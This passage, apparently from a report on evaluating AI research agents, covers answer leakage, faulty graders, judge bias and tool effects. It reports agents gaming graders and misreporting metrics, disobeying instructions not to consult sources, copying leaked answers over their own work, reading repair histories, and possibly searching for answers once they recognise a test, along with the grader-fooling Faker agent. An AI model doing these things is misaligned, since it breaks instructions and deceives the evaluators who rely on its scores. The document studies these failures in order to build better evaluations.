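Suppose the laboratory with the mice publishes its paper in October, and in November a tester uses the task on a model whose training data end in June. The model can't have learned the answer in training, but the agent can still get it in two ways. It can search the web and find the paper, which reports 412 genes. This is search-time contamination, in which a search during the test returns the question, its source or its answer. Or the task's author may have forgotten to delete her script's output from the sandbox, and the agent can open the file and read 412. This is an environment leak, in which the answer, or a strong clue to it, is in the files or software the agent receives.

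CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls both of these solution contamination. It defines this as an agent solving a task with information that the tester didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, a biologist with new data can't look up the result, because nobody has published it. CAISI points out that solution contamination can happen even when the tasks are newer than the model, so recent tasks protect only against contamination of the training data.

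*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), an audit of nine benchmarks on Princeton's leaderboard, adds a third possibility, that the testing program puts the answer into the agent's instructions. The audit argues that each possibility needs its own evidence. For example, proof that a solution was online doesn't show that the agent could reach it.

### Test questions with their answers online

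In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three question sets: Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 hard questions from many fields), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and the science exam GPQA. They checked whether any of the web addresses each agent retrieved led to a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a dataset-sharing site.

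The agents found a copy of the dataset while answering about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA and 2 to 4% in GPQA. Access to the official files for Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA is restricted, but other users had uploaded open copies. In one run, an agent worked out a wrong answer, found the dataset and submitted the dataset's answer instead.

Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the affected questions to check whether agents had found copies mainly for easy questions, which they would have got right anyway. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points on 3% of the questions, the effect on the whole score is about half a point. Han and colleagues warn that small differences can decide rankings on Humanity's Last Exam, where OpenAI's o3 led o4-mini by only 2.2 points, but half a point would not have reversed that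 lead.

The true effect could be larger, because the check recognised only certain Hugging Face addresses and missed copies on blogs or in papers. When Han and colleagues limited the search to pages from before each test's release, scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with an open search. The excluded pages may have included some that discussed the test questions and some that were just useful sources on the topic.

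The rate also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools couldn't read the site's dataset previews.

### Three grades of leakage

An agent that retrieves the address of a benchmark hasn't necessarily seen an answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* therefore separates leaks into three grades and detects each in a different way:

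| Grade | What the agent retrieves | How the study detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A web address that points to a benchmark or a site with test questions | A list of address patterns |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or source text, but not the answer | The longest stretch of text that the page and question share, divided by the question's length |
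| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and the answer | A language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which compares the page with both |

In a human check on part of one benchmark, the model caught 83% of the explicit answer leaks and raised no false alarms. The address patterns are much cruder. They cover all of GitHub and include the words "question" and "test", so an ordinary page about blood tests could match.

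The main experiment ran Tongyi Deep Research, an agent that keeps a full record of its searches, on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. In the following table, a question is flagged if the agent's search returned at least one suspicious address. Flagged questions include those with a retrieved answer.

| Benchmark | Questions | Accuracy, not flagged | Accuracy, flagged | Answers retrieved | Accuracy on those |
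|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 92.8% | 88.0% | 34 | 97% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 94.2% | 95.7% | 42 | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 90.2% | 86.1% | 507 | 95% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 37.6% | 45.0% | 23 | 74% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 20.8% | 29.2% | 3 | 100% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 74.4% | 80.0% | 9 | 89% |

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* concludes that leaks inflate scores by up to 4%, and that an agent that retrieves the answer is right over 95% of the time, however hard the task. The second claim is too strong, because on MedXpertQA, whose questions have ten options each, the agent got only 17 of the 23 questions right when it had retrieved the answer. Websites sometimes list the options in a different order, which can mislead an agent at first.

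The 4% figure appears to come from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8% on all questions and 20.8% on the unflagged ones. But the agent retrieved the answers to only three of the 149 questions. Even if it would have got all three wrong without the leak, they account for only two of the four points.

The comparison is valid only if flagged and unflagged questions are equally hard. The study assumes they are, but the MedQA and MedMCQA results make this doubtful. Leaks should raise the score on flagged questions, but the agent scored 4.8 points lower on them in MedQA and 4.1 points lower in MedMCQA, even though it had retrieved the answer to about a third of the flagged MedMCQA questions. This is probably because the agent answers easy questions after a search or two but keeps searching on hard ones, and each extra search is another chance to hit a suspicious address. Flagged questions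 would then be harder on average, and the comparison would understate the benefit of leaks. On the other benchmarks, the flagged questions may have been easier, which would overstate it.

The estimate for MedMCQA depends heavily on this assumption. The agent correctly answered about 95% of the 507 questions with retrieved answers. If it would otherwise have scored 90.2% on them, as it did on the unflagged questions, the leaks added about one point to its overall score. If it would have scored 72.5%, its result on the whole benchmark without web search, the leaks added more than five points.

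The record of each search gives better evidence that agents use what they find, because it tracks the agent's answers to the same question over time. On MedQA, 8% of the agent's provisional answers were correct just before it retrieved the answer and 90% just after. The first figure is low partly because the study counts a step with no provisional answer as wrong. The increase also doesn't show how often the agent would eventually have been right without retrieving the answer. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but its score was only slightly higher with search (99%) than without (97%).

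### Running the leaked questions again

Blocking the leak and giving the agent the same questions again produces a fairer estimate. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) did this with five agents on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take long web searches to answer. Leaks occurred in 2.1% to 11.2% of the runs, and blocking them lowered the agents' overall scores by 0.1 to 5.1 points.

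Agents-A1, the agent with the largest drop, had answered 91.6% of the leaked questions correctly, and it still answered 46.5% of them correctly with the leaks blocked. If the testers had marked every leaked question wrong, its overall score would have fallen by about ten points, twice the drop they measured. A second attempt is also inexact, because results vary from run to run, but it gives the agent credit for questions it can answer without the leaks.

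Anthropic used both methods when it corrected its BrowseComp results for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that an improved detection system found leaked solutions that the first system had missed. For the best single-agent set-up, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. For a multi-agent set-up, it blocked the leaking pages and reran 11 questions. Eight answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost 0.9 points.

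Anthropic made the same kind of correction for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that model got only 5 of its 11 rerun questions right. Its best single-agent score fell from 74.72% to 74.01%.

These changes are small, but the Opus case is still worrying because Anthropic linked the correction to an article about the model's awareness that it was being evaluated. An agent that recognises the benchmark can look for the answers on purpose, so the rate of accidental leaks may underestimate how often a more capable agent will find them.

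### Answers left in the test environment

CAISI lists three common sources of environment leaks: leftover solution files, configuration files and the saved history of a software project. History is a particular problem for benchmarks that ask an agent to repair an old bug, because the later versions contain the repair. GPT-5.4 took advantage of this in *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of finding bugs in systems that run on several computers. The designers flagged leaks in 102 of its 360 attempts (28.3%). The working folders' names also included the number of the original bug report, which helped agents look up the repair. After the designers removed the later history, they flagged only four attempts (1.1%).

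Scientific tasks often start from a researcher's complete folder, which can include the finished analysis. When *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) adapted questions from BixBench, it had to leave out the reference notebooks and the data fields that contained answers. Agents may also find answers if they can see outside their own folders. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a software benchmark, set aside its first results after an audit showed that agents could have read the reference solutions. It then moved the agents into separate containers and placed a marked file outside to check that no agent could read it.

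Earlier runs can also leave useful files behind. In the tests for *Scientific Agents* (2026), some jobs may have shared a container, so a later agent could have inherited software or saved files from an earlier one. The testers found two cases in which an agent listed a folder's contents, but they found no sign that any agent read another run's results. Inherited software wouldn't reveal an answer, but it could save an agent the time that others spent installing it.

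Designers can prevent environment leaks more reliably than search-time contamination because they control the files. A network connection makes these leaks harder to prevent. In one set of repair tasks, CAISI let agents go online to install software, and in two of 498 tasks o3 used the connection to read a newer version of the program it was supposed to repair.

### What each remedy costs

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent not to look up the answers, but some agents do so anyway. *Wiki Live Challenge* (2026) asked research agents to write encyclopedia articles without using Wikipedia, and several read the original articles. Some agents that read them often still wrote poor articles, while one that very rarely did scored well. The other remedies limit what the agent can reach or check what it did.

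| Remedy | What the agent loses compared with a working scientist | What can still leak |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked sites | A few websites, and sometimes harmless pages | Copies on other sites |
| Offline run | All literature and online data | Files in the environment |
| Dated corpus | Recent papers and most of the open web | Papers with wrong dates |
| Private tasks | Nothing | The published source, if there is one |
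| Transcript review | Nothing | Anything the reviewer misses |

Blocking websites works only for the copies of the answers that a tester knows about. Searching for marker strings doesn't always find the rest, because Han and colleagues found uploads from which someone had removed the marker. Restricting the agent to a specialised search service isn't a reliable alternative. Valyu Deep Research, which draws on curated sources, retrieved no answers for 100 MedQA questions, but it often retrieved them for 100 questions from PubMedQA, which are based on abstracts in the medical database PubMed. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* gives the PubMedQA leak rate as 78% in one place and 65% in another.

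The risk that an agent will find the answers during the test depends on how much its sources overlap with the benchmark's. For research tasks based on published papers, the overlap is almost complete, because the agent needs the same literature that contains the answers.

**Offline runs.** Switching off the network stops the agent from finding answers online. *GameLogicBench* (2026), a test of game programming, compared runs with and without network access. With access, four of the five set-ups retrieved the original source code, and all four solved more tasks than they did offline. But an offline run also removes legitimate help. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) bans web access in software tests, even though some bug reports link to pages the agent needs, on the grounds that the risk of a leak outweighs the loss. An offline run would not work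 for a literature review, because the task requires searching for papers online.

A dated corpus hides papers published after a chosen date but lets the agent read earlier work. *Inspire* (2026), a test of literature search, sets the date three months before the target paper appeared. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) applies date limits to 25 biomedical studies first published between July and September 2026, after the stated training cutoffs of all eight models tested. The agents had to find and analyse public data, and they needed earlier papers for details such as how a survey defines its variables.

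Filtering by date can fail because some databases give 1 January as the date when they know only the year, so a paper from September can look eight months older. Li and colleagues checked every record's date a second time, blocked each source paper by name and limited the agents' other downloads to approved sites. None of the 8,071 records that the tools returned had a date after the cutoff. However, the agents had no general web search, and a page with an early date can still contain later information.

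Even with these controls, a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent analysed the data. Without data or tools, the eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks, compared with 56% to 95% in the full environment. Li and colleagues also gave GPT-6 Sol only the research questions from 2,131 new papers. It correctly predicted the direction and statistical significance of 83% of the findings that showed an effect, but only 16% of those that showed none. Many published findings are what a well-read person would expect, so even a test in which the agent can't look up the answers needs a comparison run without data or tools.

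Keeping the tasks secret doesn't change the agent's working conditions, but the agent can still find a published study that a task is based on. Search records can also reveal secret tasks. Han and colleagues warn that test questions can spread when testers publish an agent's logs.

Reviewing transcripts after the test can show whether an agent looked up the answers, without restricting what it does. For Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked a list of sites, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 read every transcript, and had people check the ones it flagged. A later version of the review system found three more cases, which lowered Opus 4.6's score from 53.1% to 53.0%. Outsiders often can't do this kind of review, because commercial research agents may show only a summary and the addresses they visited.

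Simple rules for reviewing transcripts can be unfair to the agent. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* counts a successful run as a failure if the agent used certain commands for viewing a project's history, even if those commands didn't reveal the solution. Rerunning the task without the leak would be fairer, but it could be expensive for a research task that takes many hours.

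### When a legitimate search finds the source paper

Suppose the agent analysing the mouse data searches for the usual way to correct for processing day in liver studies, and the third result is the laboratory's own paper. A careful scientist would run the same search, but it has given the agent the answer, 412.

This is still contamination under CAISI's definition if the test is meant to show how the agent would handle new data. The definition depends on what information the agent had, not on why it searched. If the task is to reproduce the paper or find earlier work on the drug, reading the paper is part of the job. Benchmark designers therefore have to decide before the test whether a page counts as a leak or a legitimate source.

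*Collider-Bench* (2026) asks agents to reproduce analyses from particle physics. They may consult public records for details such as how the original team grouped its measurements, but they must calculate the final numbers themselves. This resembles real reproduction work, but the rule is hard to enforce because the benchmark records each run without using the record in the main score. An agent could also follow the rule and still benefit from knowing the published answer. In the mouse task, it could try several reasonable corrections and keep the one that gave a number closest to 412. Its code would really calculate that number, and a rerun from scratch would produce the same result.

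The problem is harder with medical reviews, because a good search for the studies behind a review will often turn up the review itself. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) used 268 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews weigh all the evidence on a medical question. All of the reviews were newer than the training data of the models in the main test. The agents were given the question and had to reach a conclusion from the underlying studies, but they used the review's conclusion even when their instructions told them not to.

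Jung and colleagues therefore filtered the search results to remove the target review, anything published after it and any web page containing the word "cochrane". An LLM judge split each agent's conclusion into separate facts and compared them with the review to produce an F1 score. With the filter, scores fell by between 0.020 and 0.172, and the best agent, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 with the filter.

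Some of that drop may come from lost evidence, since many medical papers mention Cochrane only because their authors searched its database. In a manual check of 150 results, about 93% of those the filter removed were leaks, and it caught about 97% of the leaks. The ones it missed were indirect, such as news reports about the review. The team extended the filter after one agent used a memorised identifier to fetch a review from another database.

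Earlier versions of the same review can also reach the agent. Jung and colleagues accept this as partly realistic, because experts who update a review start from the previous version. Allowing earlier versions is sensible in a test of new work, since an expert would have the old version but not the new conclusion. However, it makes some questions easier than others, depending on how much the conclusion has changed.

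An agent can also find the source paper and fail to use it well. Submitting a review's own conclusion as the answer scored about 0.95, while the best agent in the main test scored 0.508 with unrestricted access. How often agents open the source paper would therefore be a poor measure of how much their scores are inflated.

Testers can learn more by giving the agent the source on purpose and measuring how much it helps. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a test of finding papers that inspired later research, runs agents under several conditions: from memory, with the later paper's title and abstract, with web search, and with that paper's bibliography. The bibliography condition gives an upper limit on what a leak could add. A tester could similarly run the mouse task once with the laboratory's paper hidden and once with it in the folder. If the agent does about equally well in both conditions over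 enough tasks, finding the source by accident matters little. If it does much better with the paper, the tester should rerun every task in which the agent found its source.

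## Faulty tasks and unreliable graders

Even if the agent analysing the mouse data has no internet access, no answer in its files and no memory of the study, its score can still be wrong. It might report 409, which is correct, and get a 0 because the grader accepts only 412. Or it might skip the correction for processing day, report 655, which is wrong, and get a 1 because the task's author forgot the correction too.

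These two errors affect strong and weak agents differently. Let $p$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $r$ the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and $f$ the share of bad work that it accepts. The agent's expected score is

$$S = (1-r)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

If a grader rejects 10% of correct solutions and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, an agent that solves 90% of the tasks scores 82% and one that solves 10% scores 18%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 64. An agent that solves half the tasks still scores 50%, because the errors cancel out. Rejecting correct answers mostly lowers the scores of good agents, as when CORE-Bench's script rejected valid answers from Claude Opus 4.5, while accepting incorrect answers mostly raises the scores of weak agents.

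### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns the known problems into a checklist for benchmark designers. The first of its two main conditions, task validity, means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. The second, outcome validity, means that the grader gives a pass if and only if the agent has solved the task. In the mouse task, leaving out the statistics package violates task validity, and demanding an exact match violates outcome validity.

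The team applied the checklist to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in how they reported results. One of them, τ-bench, tests customer-service agents and includes some impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, where the right response is to leave the booking alone. An agent that did nothing therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, underestimated one agent's ability. Several websites had changed since the benchmark's release, which lowered the agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points.

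Only one of the ten benchmarks, MLE-bench, is close to scientific research, so these failure rates may not apply to science benchmarks, but their designers can still use the same checks. They can run an agent that does nothing and check its score, or look for tasks with odd results. An easy task that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may contain a shortcut.

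### BenchGuard

Someone still has to read every task to apply a checklist. Tu and colleagues built BenchGuard, a tool that has language models do the reading. It puts a task's instruction, reference solution, grading script and environment into a single prompt and asks the model to look for places where they disagree. The team sorts defects into four classes, with 14 subtypes in all. The last two columns of this table count the defects from the two benchmarks on which they tested the tool:

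| Class of defect | Example | ScienceAgentBench | BixBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The program calculates the wrong quantity | 4 | 3 |
| Grader | The script checks for something the instruction didn't ask for | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction | A necessary choice of method is missing | 7 | 21 |
| Environment | A required package is missing | 0 | 0 |

The model first works out what the instruction requires. It then traces the reference program and the grading script line by line, looks for information missing from the instruction, and checks the software and file paths. Finally, it merges duplicates, counting two problems as separate defects only if one could be repaired without the other. It does not report missing details that an agent could find by opening the files, such as column names. Each finding comes with its evidence, a severity and a confidence score, and a person decides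 whether it is a real defect.

One of the defects in ScienceAgentBench, the set of 102 data-analysis tasks, shows why it helps to compare a task's instruction with its grading script. The instruction asks for a list of drugs, one per line, in SMILES, a notation that writes a molecule's structure as a line of text. But the grading script searches the list for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that follows the instruction fails, while one that writes names instead could pass. The instruction and the script both look reasonable on their own, and the task had passed several rounds of human review.

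BenchGuard found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators confirmed. Claude Opus 4.6 found 10 of them from the task materials alone, and the other four models found 7 each. These results can't be used to estimate what share of the benchmark's defects BenchGuard catches, because the 12 include only defects it found.

BixBench provides a more independent test because experts had separately reviewed 50 of its questions (the Verified-50 set) and revised the question or answer in 17 of them. Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate issues and ran BenchGuard with five models, which cost $14.38. At least one model identified exactly the same problem as the experts for 20 of the 24 issues (83.3%). The best single model, Opus 4.6, did so for 13.

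The team used a language model to judge whether a finding matched an expert's revision. They checked its exact matches by hand and found no errors, but two other models counted 19 and 17 matches, compared with the first model's 20. The result is therefore between 71% and 83%, depending on how strictly one defines a match.

Most of the experts' revisions added information missing from the questions. One question is about which genes differ between patients and healthy people, but the reference program also adjusts for sex, so an agent that doesn't can get a different number and fail. As with the processing day in the mouse task, whether this is a defect depends on what the author wanted to test.

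The five models produced 383 findings, of which 272 didn't match any of the experts' revisions. The team sorted these 272 in under an hour. Many were complaints about grading details that wouldn't change a score, or objections to defensible scientific choices. But 24, covering five tasks, pointed to contradictions that could change the answer. In one task, the reference program drops two samples that the instruction never mentions, which all five models flagged but the experts had not. In another, the grader removes the minus sign from answers. The team counts the problems in these five tasks only as possible defects, so BenchGuard's rate of false alarms remains unknown.

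After ScienceAgentBench repaired its tasks, the score of the small open model Qwen3-14B rose from 9.1% to 10.3%, while that of a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B fell from 43.1% to 41.2% on a different measure. These changes are small, but a stronger agent would probably gain more from the repairs, since it produces more correct work that a faulty grader could reject.

### How well LLM judges agree with experts

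An LLM judge's errors are harder to spot than a grading script's, because a script makes the same mistake every time and a person can find it by reading the code. In their checklist, Zhu and colleagues therefore ask designers for evidence that the judge is accurate, is consistent with itself and agrees with people.

Judges do well on narrow yes-or-no criteria. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of software specifications, two people independently graded 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single LLM judgment agreed with a person on 89.9%. Two graders who pass most criteria will often agree by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa,

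$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.75 between the two people and 0.74 between the judge and a person, so the judge was about as good as a second human grader.

Agreement between AI judges and experts is much lower when they compare two research reports and choose the better one. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had experts compare ten pairs of reports by AI agents, with five experts for each pair. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts agreed with each other even less often. GPT-5.5 matched the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, its true rate of agreement with individual experts could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

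Bragg and colleagues checked the judge for ScholarQA-CS2, AstaBench's test of long answers with citations, by having experts rank answers from six systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.467, so the two rankings agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs of systems. Most of the disagreement involved Elicit, whose answers the experts consistently ranked lower than the judge did. Without Elicit, the rankings agreed on 9 of 10 pairs. Elicit's score of 85.5% on this test may therefore overstate how useful experts find its answers.

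The same judge also checks whether a quotation supports a claim, but not whether the cited paper exists or contains the quotation. To reduce this problem, the team discarded quotations from systems without access to real papers. The rubric came partly from the tested systems' answers, which gives those systems an advantage. When the team excluded each system's answers from the rubric in turn, three of the five systems they tried lost an average of 2.5 points on the part of the score for covering the expected content.

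Some validation studies use an easier test. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five annotators read an LLM judge's scores for research reports, along with its reasons, and called 97.5% of the scores reasonable. This figure isn't comparable with the 68% above, because a person who sees a plausible explanation may accept a score they wouldn't have given. It is better to have experts grade the work before they see the judge's scores.

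Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can miss problems that the rubric leaves out. Lee and colleagues asked scientists to criticise agents' papers from Into the Unknown in their own words, then checked whether the rubric covered each criticism. It covered 94% of the criticisms about major weaknesses, but only 75% of those about scientific quality and impact. The 75% figure is uncertain, with a margin of error that extends down to 52%, but it fits the general pattern that it is harder to write criteria for quality than for missing steps.

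Language models tend to be lenient judges when given little more than a rating scale. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared scientists' ratings of research ideas with those of three language models. The scientists used the whole scale and rated weak ideas harshly, while the models' ratings clustered in the upper middle, treating almost every idea as acceptable. The models also rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones. All three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research) are now old, and newer ones may be stricter.

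### Preference for a judge's own family

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. This bias is hard to measure because the answers it favours may actually be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) discusses earlier work showing that simple comparisons do not separate bias from real differences in quality.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check to establish which answers had failed. Some judge models were over 50% more likely to pass a failed answer if they had written it themselves. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 10% of other models' failures might pass more than 15% of its own. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias changed models' scores by up to 10 points, which would be enough to reverse many rankings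 on research benchmarks.

Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to reduce a model judge's bias toward its own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how judges ranked their own medical answers with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge ranked its own answers more favorably than the outside judges did, including a Qwen model whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Removing the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so the bias seems to come from something in the answers themselves, such as their style.

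Pombal and colleagues found that combining several judges reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Into the Unknown instead uses one judge, GPT-6 Astra, to grade each submission four times, which evens out random variation but would leave any bias toward its own papers in place.

### Credit for work that never happened

AstaBench includes an agent whose only purpose is to test the graders. This agent, called Faker, asks GPT-4.1 to invent the report, code and result files of a successful project without running any experiments. On E2E-Bench, the whole-project benchmark, Bragg and colleagues compared Faker with agents that tried to do the work:

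| Agent | E2E-Bench | E2E-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Asta v0, Ai2's own agent | 70.4% | 67.3% |
| GPT-5 in the ReAct loop | 30.0% | 42.1% |
| Faker, using GPT-4.1 | 39.2% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4.1 in the ReAct loop | 19.3% | 14.8% |

On the easier set, GPT-4.1 scored twice as high for making up projects as for attempting them, at about three cents per project. The judge examined the report, code and files separately, but Faker had made up all three. The judge still gave the best real agents much higher scores, but a score of 67% on E2E-Bench-Hard should be compared with the 25% an agent could get for made-up work, not with zero. Faker completed none of the projects in full. Counting only fully completed projects therefore rules out fakes, but it hardly separates real agents, since the best completed only 3 to 5%.

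These scores come from the original judge. Ai2 had to replace it in April 2026 because the developer was retiring the model, and the new judge, a newer model from the same family, is stricter about invented work. The announcement gives no new score for Faker, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remains. The change also means that E2E-Bench scores in the 2025 paper aren't comparable with those on the current leaderboard, even for the same agent. Ai2 replaced the ScholarQA-CS2 judge at the same time, but those scores stayed about the same.

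Errors of method are much easier to detect with access to the files from the work. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026) cites an experiment that tested how well hidden errors could be detected in papers by automated research systems. Accuracy was 53.7% from the manuscript alone and 81.5% with the files, on a balanced set of papers where guessing would be right about half the time. The same review cites a test in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers. That figure is the worst case among several deliberate attempts to fool them, and doesn't measure how often real conferences accept such papers.

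### Grader gaming

Faker's designers set out to fool the grader, but an agent that is only trying to get a good score may also fool it. CAISI calls this grader gaming and defines it as earning a high score from an automatic grader without solving the intended task. Agents can do this because a grader only approximates what the tester wants. Unlike contamination, grader gaming doesn't require the agent to find the answer. In CAISI's own tests, mostly of software and security tasks with models from 2025 and earlier, successful cheating of either kind was fairly rare, but attempts were much more common.

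*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes grader gaming in research tasks. The researchers gave agents the papers, code and data from published machine-learning benchmarks in science and asked them to improve on the best result. In 5 of 12 pilot tasks, the reported improvement came at least partly from how the agent measured or reported its results rather than from a better model. The researchers don't assume the agents meant to deceive anyone, because the original code often lacked a clear definition of the metric or a fixed test set.

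After the pilot, the researchers cleaned up the tasks and divided the work between three agents. One improves the model without access to the test data, a second scores the finished model, and a third checks the record of the run for cheating. In the full study of 25 tasks, the auditing agents flagged no runs. They could have missed some cheating, but auditors from three different model families had caught every known case in the pilot, and people who checked a sample of the clean runs agreed with them. Because the tasks were also clearer, the study can't show how much dividing the work helped on its own. The agents still improved on the published result in all 20 benchmarks, mostly through routine engineering such as tuning the training settings.

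### Choosing between scripts, judges and experts

| Grader | Cost | Consistency | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Very low once someone has written and checked it | Usually the same score for the same output | Valid answers in an unexpected form, and right numbers from wrong methods |
| LLM judge | Low to moderate | High on narrow criteria, lower on whole reports | Invented work, and problems that the rubric leaves out |
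| Human expert | High | Experts often disagree about whole reports | Mismatches between files, and choices so familiar that they go unmentioned |

Experts make mistakes. Physicists made errors in their own solutions for TheoPhysEval, and the BixBench reviewers missed the two dropped samples. Experts are still the best check on whether a result matters or an unusual method is sound, because no script or rubric can list every good answer in advance.

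The strengths of the three are different enough that combining them makes sense. A script can check the numbers and rerun the code, a judge with access to the logs can grade the written parts, and experts can grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample gives estimates of $r$ and $f$, which the tester can use to correct the score:

$$p = \frac{S - f}{1 - r - f}.$$

Suppose a judge passes 60% of an agent's reports, and the experts find from their sample that it rejects 15% of good reports and accepts 10% of bad ones. The agent's real success rate is then about 67%. But if the agent belongs to the same model family as the judge, and the judge accepts 20% of its bad reports, a 60% pass rate means a real success rate of only about 62%. The experts therefore need to grade a sample from each agent, because error rates measured on one agent may be wrong for another.

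## How tools, guidance and budget change a score

In the mouse task, the agent failed without the statistics package or the mention of processing day, although the model was the same. A two-minute limit might have ended the run before the agent could fix the crash. A tester has to choose the tools, instructions and budget even when the reference answer is correct and the grader is reliable, and the score applies only to those choices.

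### What each set of tools measures

| Condition | What the agent can use | What the score mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | The question | What the model knows or can work out |
| Offline sandbox | Data files and general software | Analysis and programming, with background knowledge from memory |
| Dated corpus | Papers from before a set date | Finding and using earlier work |
| Open web | Whatever the search tool returns | The same, plus the quality of the search tool and any leaked answers |
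| Specialist tools | Scientific software, databases or simulators | How well the model and the tools work together |

Testers often combine tools, for example by giving an agent a sandbox and a dated corpus. Each addition brings the test closer to a scientist's normal working conditions but makes it harder to tell what produced a good score.

Running the same model under several conditions can show how much tools change its score. *AgentHop* (2026) did this with questions that require following citations from one scientific paper to another. GPT-5.3 Codex answered 48.6% correctly from memory, 79.3% when it could follow references and read papers, and 82.5% when it could also search by keyword. Two weaker models gained 23 and 35 points from following references and reading papers, then another 10 and 3 from keyword search. *AgentHop* concludes that keyword search is dispensable. That may be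 true for an agent that already has the other tools, but keyword search might have raised scores much more if it had been added first.

Extra tools can also make an agent more expensive to run. In an experiment in *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026), agents did everyday tasks with either the tools chosen for the task or every tool available. With every tool, they used about 17,000 more tokens (the short pieces of text that models process and developers charge for). Their success rate was 2.9 points lower, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 7.0 points to a gain of 0.5, so the extra tools may not have reduced it.

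Measuring the effect of web access takes care, because turning it on can change other things too. *OWE-Bench* (2026) is well designed for this. Five models attempted each of its 26 engineering tasks eight times with search and eight times without, with the same budgets and the same instructions except for a short section on web access. The search tool returned pages from a snapshot taken on 1 October 2026, so every run with search used the same version of the web. An agent could make at most 50 searches and 100 page requests.

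In a follow-up on five tasks, the testers told two of the models to research earlier work before writing any code. That instruction could help even an agent with no web access, because it makes the agent think before it starts. So the testers gave a control group a matching instruction to draw on what it already knew and what was in its environment.

### When two agents have different tools

Many comparisons are less careful. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested eleven models with tools on scientific questions that include images. Ten had web search and a code interpreter, but Gemini 4 Argon had only web search. If Gemini gained less from tools than another model did, it might have used them less well, or it might have needed a code interpreter to run a calculation.

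An invented example shows why the problem can't be solved by adjusting the scores afterwards. Two models attempt the same 100 data-analysis tasks, first with plain Python and then with a statistics package as well:

| | Plain Python | Python and statistics package |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 58 | 64 |
| Model B | 45 | 78 |

Model A leads Model B by 13 points with plain Python, but B leads by 14 when they have a statistics package. A is good at writing statistical tests from scratch, so the package adds little to its score. B is bad at writing them but good at picking the right function from the package.

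Now suppose that A's developer publishes its score with plain Python and B's developer publishes its score with the package. Readers see 58 and 78. The 20-point gap can be split into a part due to the tools and a part due to the model in two ways:

$$78 - 58 = \underbrace{(78 - 45)}_{\text{tools}} + \underbrace{(45 - 58)}_{\text{model}} = 33 - 13,$$

$$78 - 58 = \underbrace{(64 - 58)}_{\text{tools}} + \underbrace{(78 - 64)}_{\text{model}} = 6 + 14.$$

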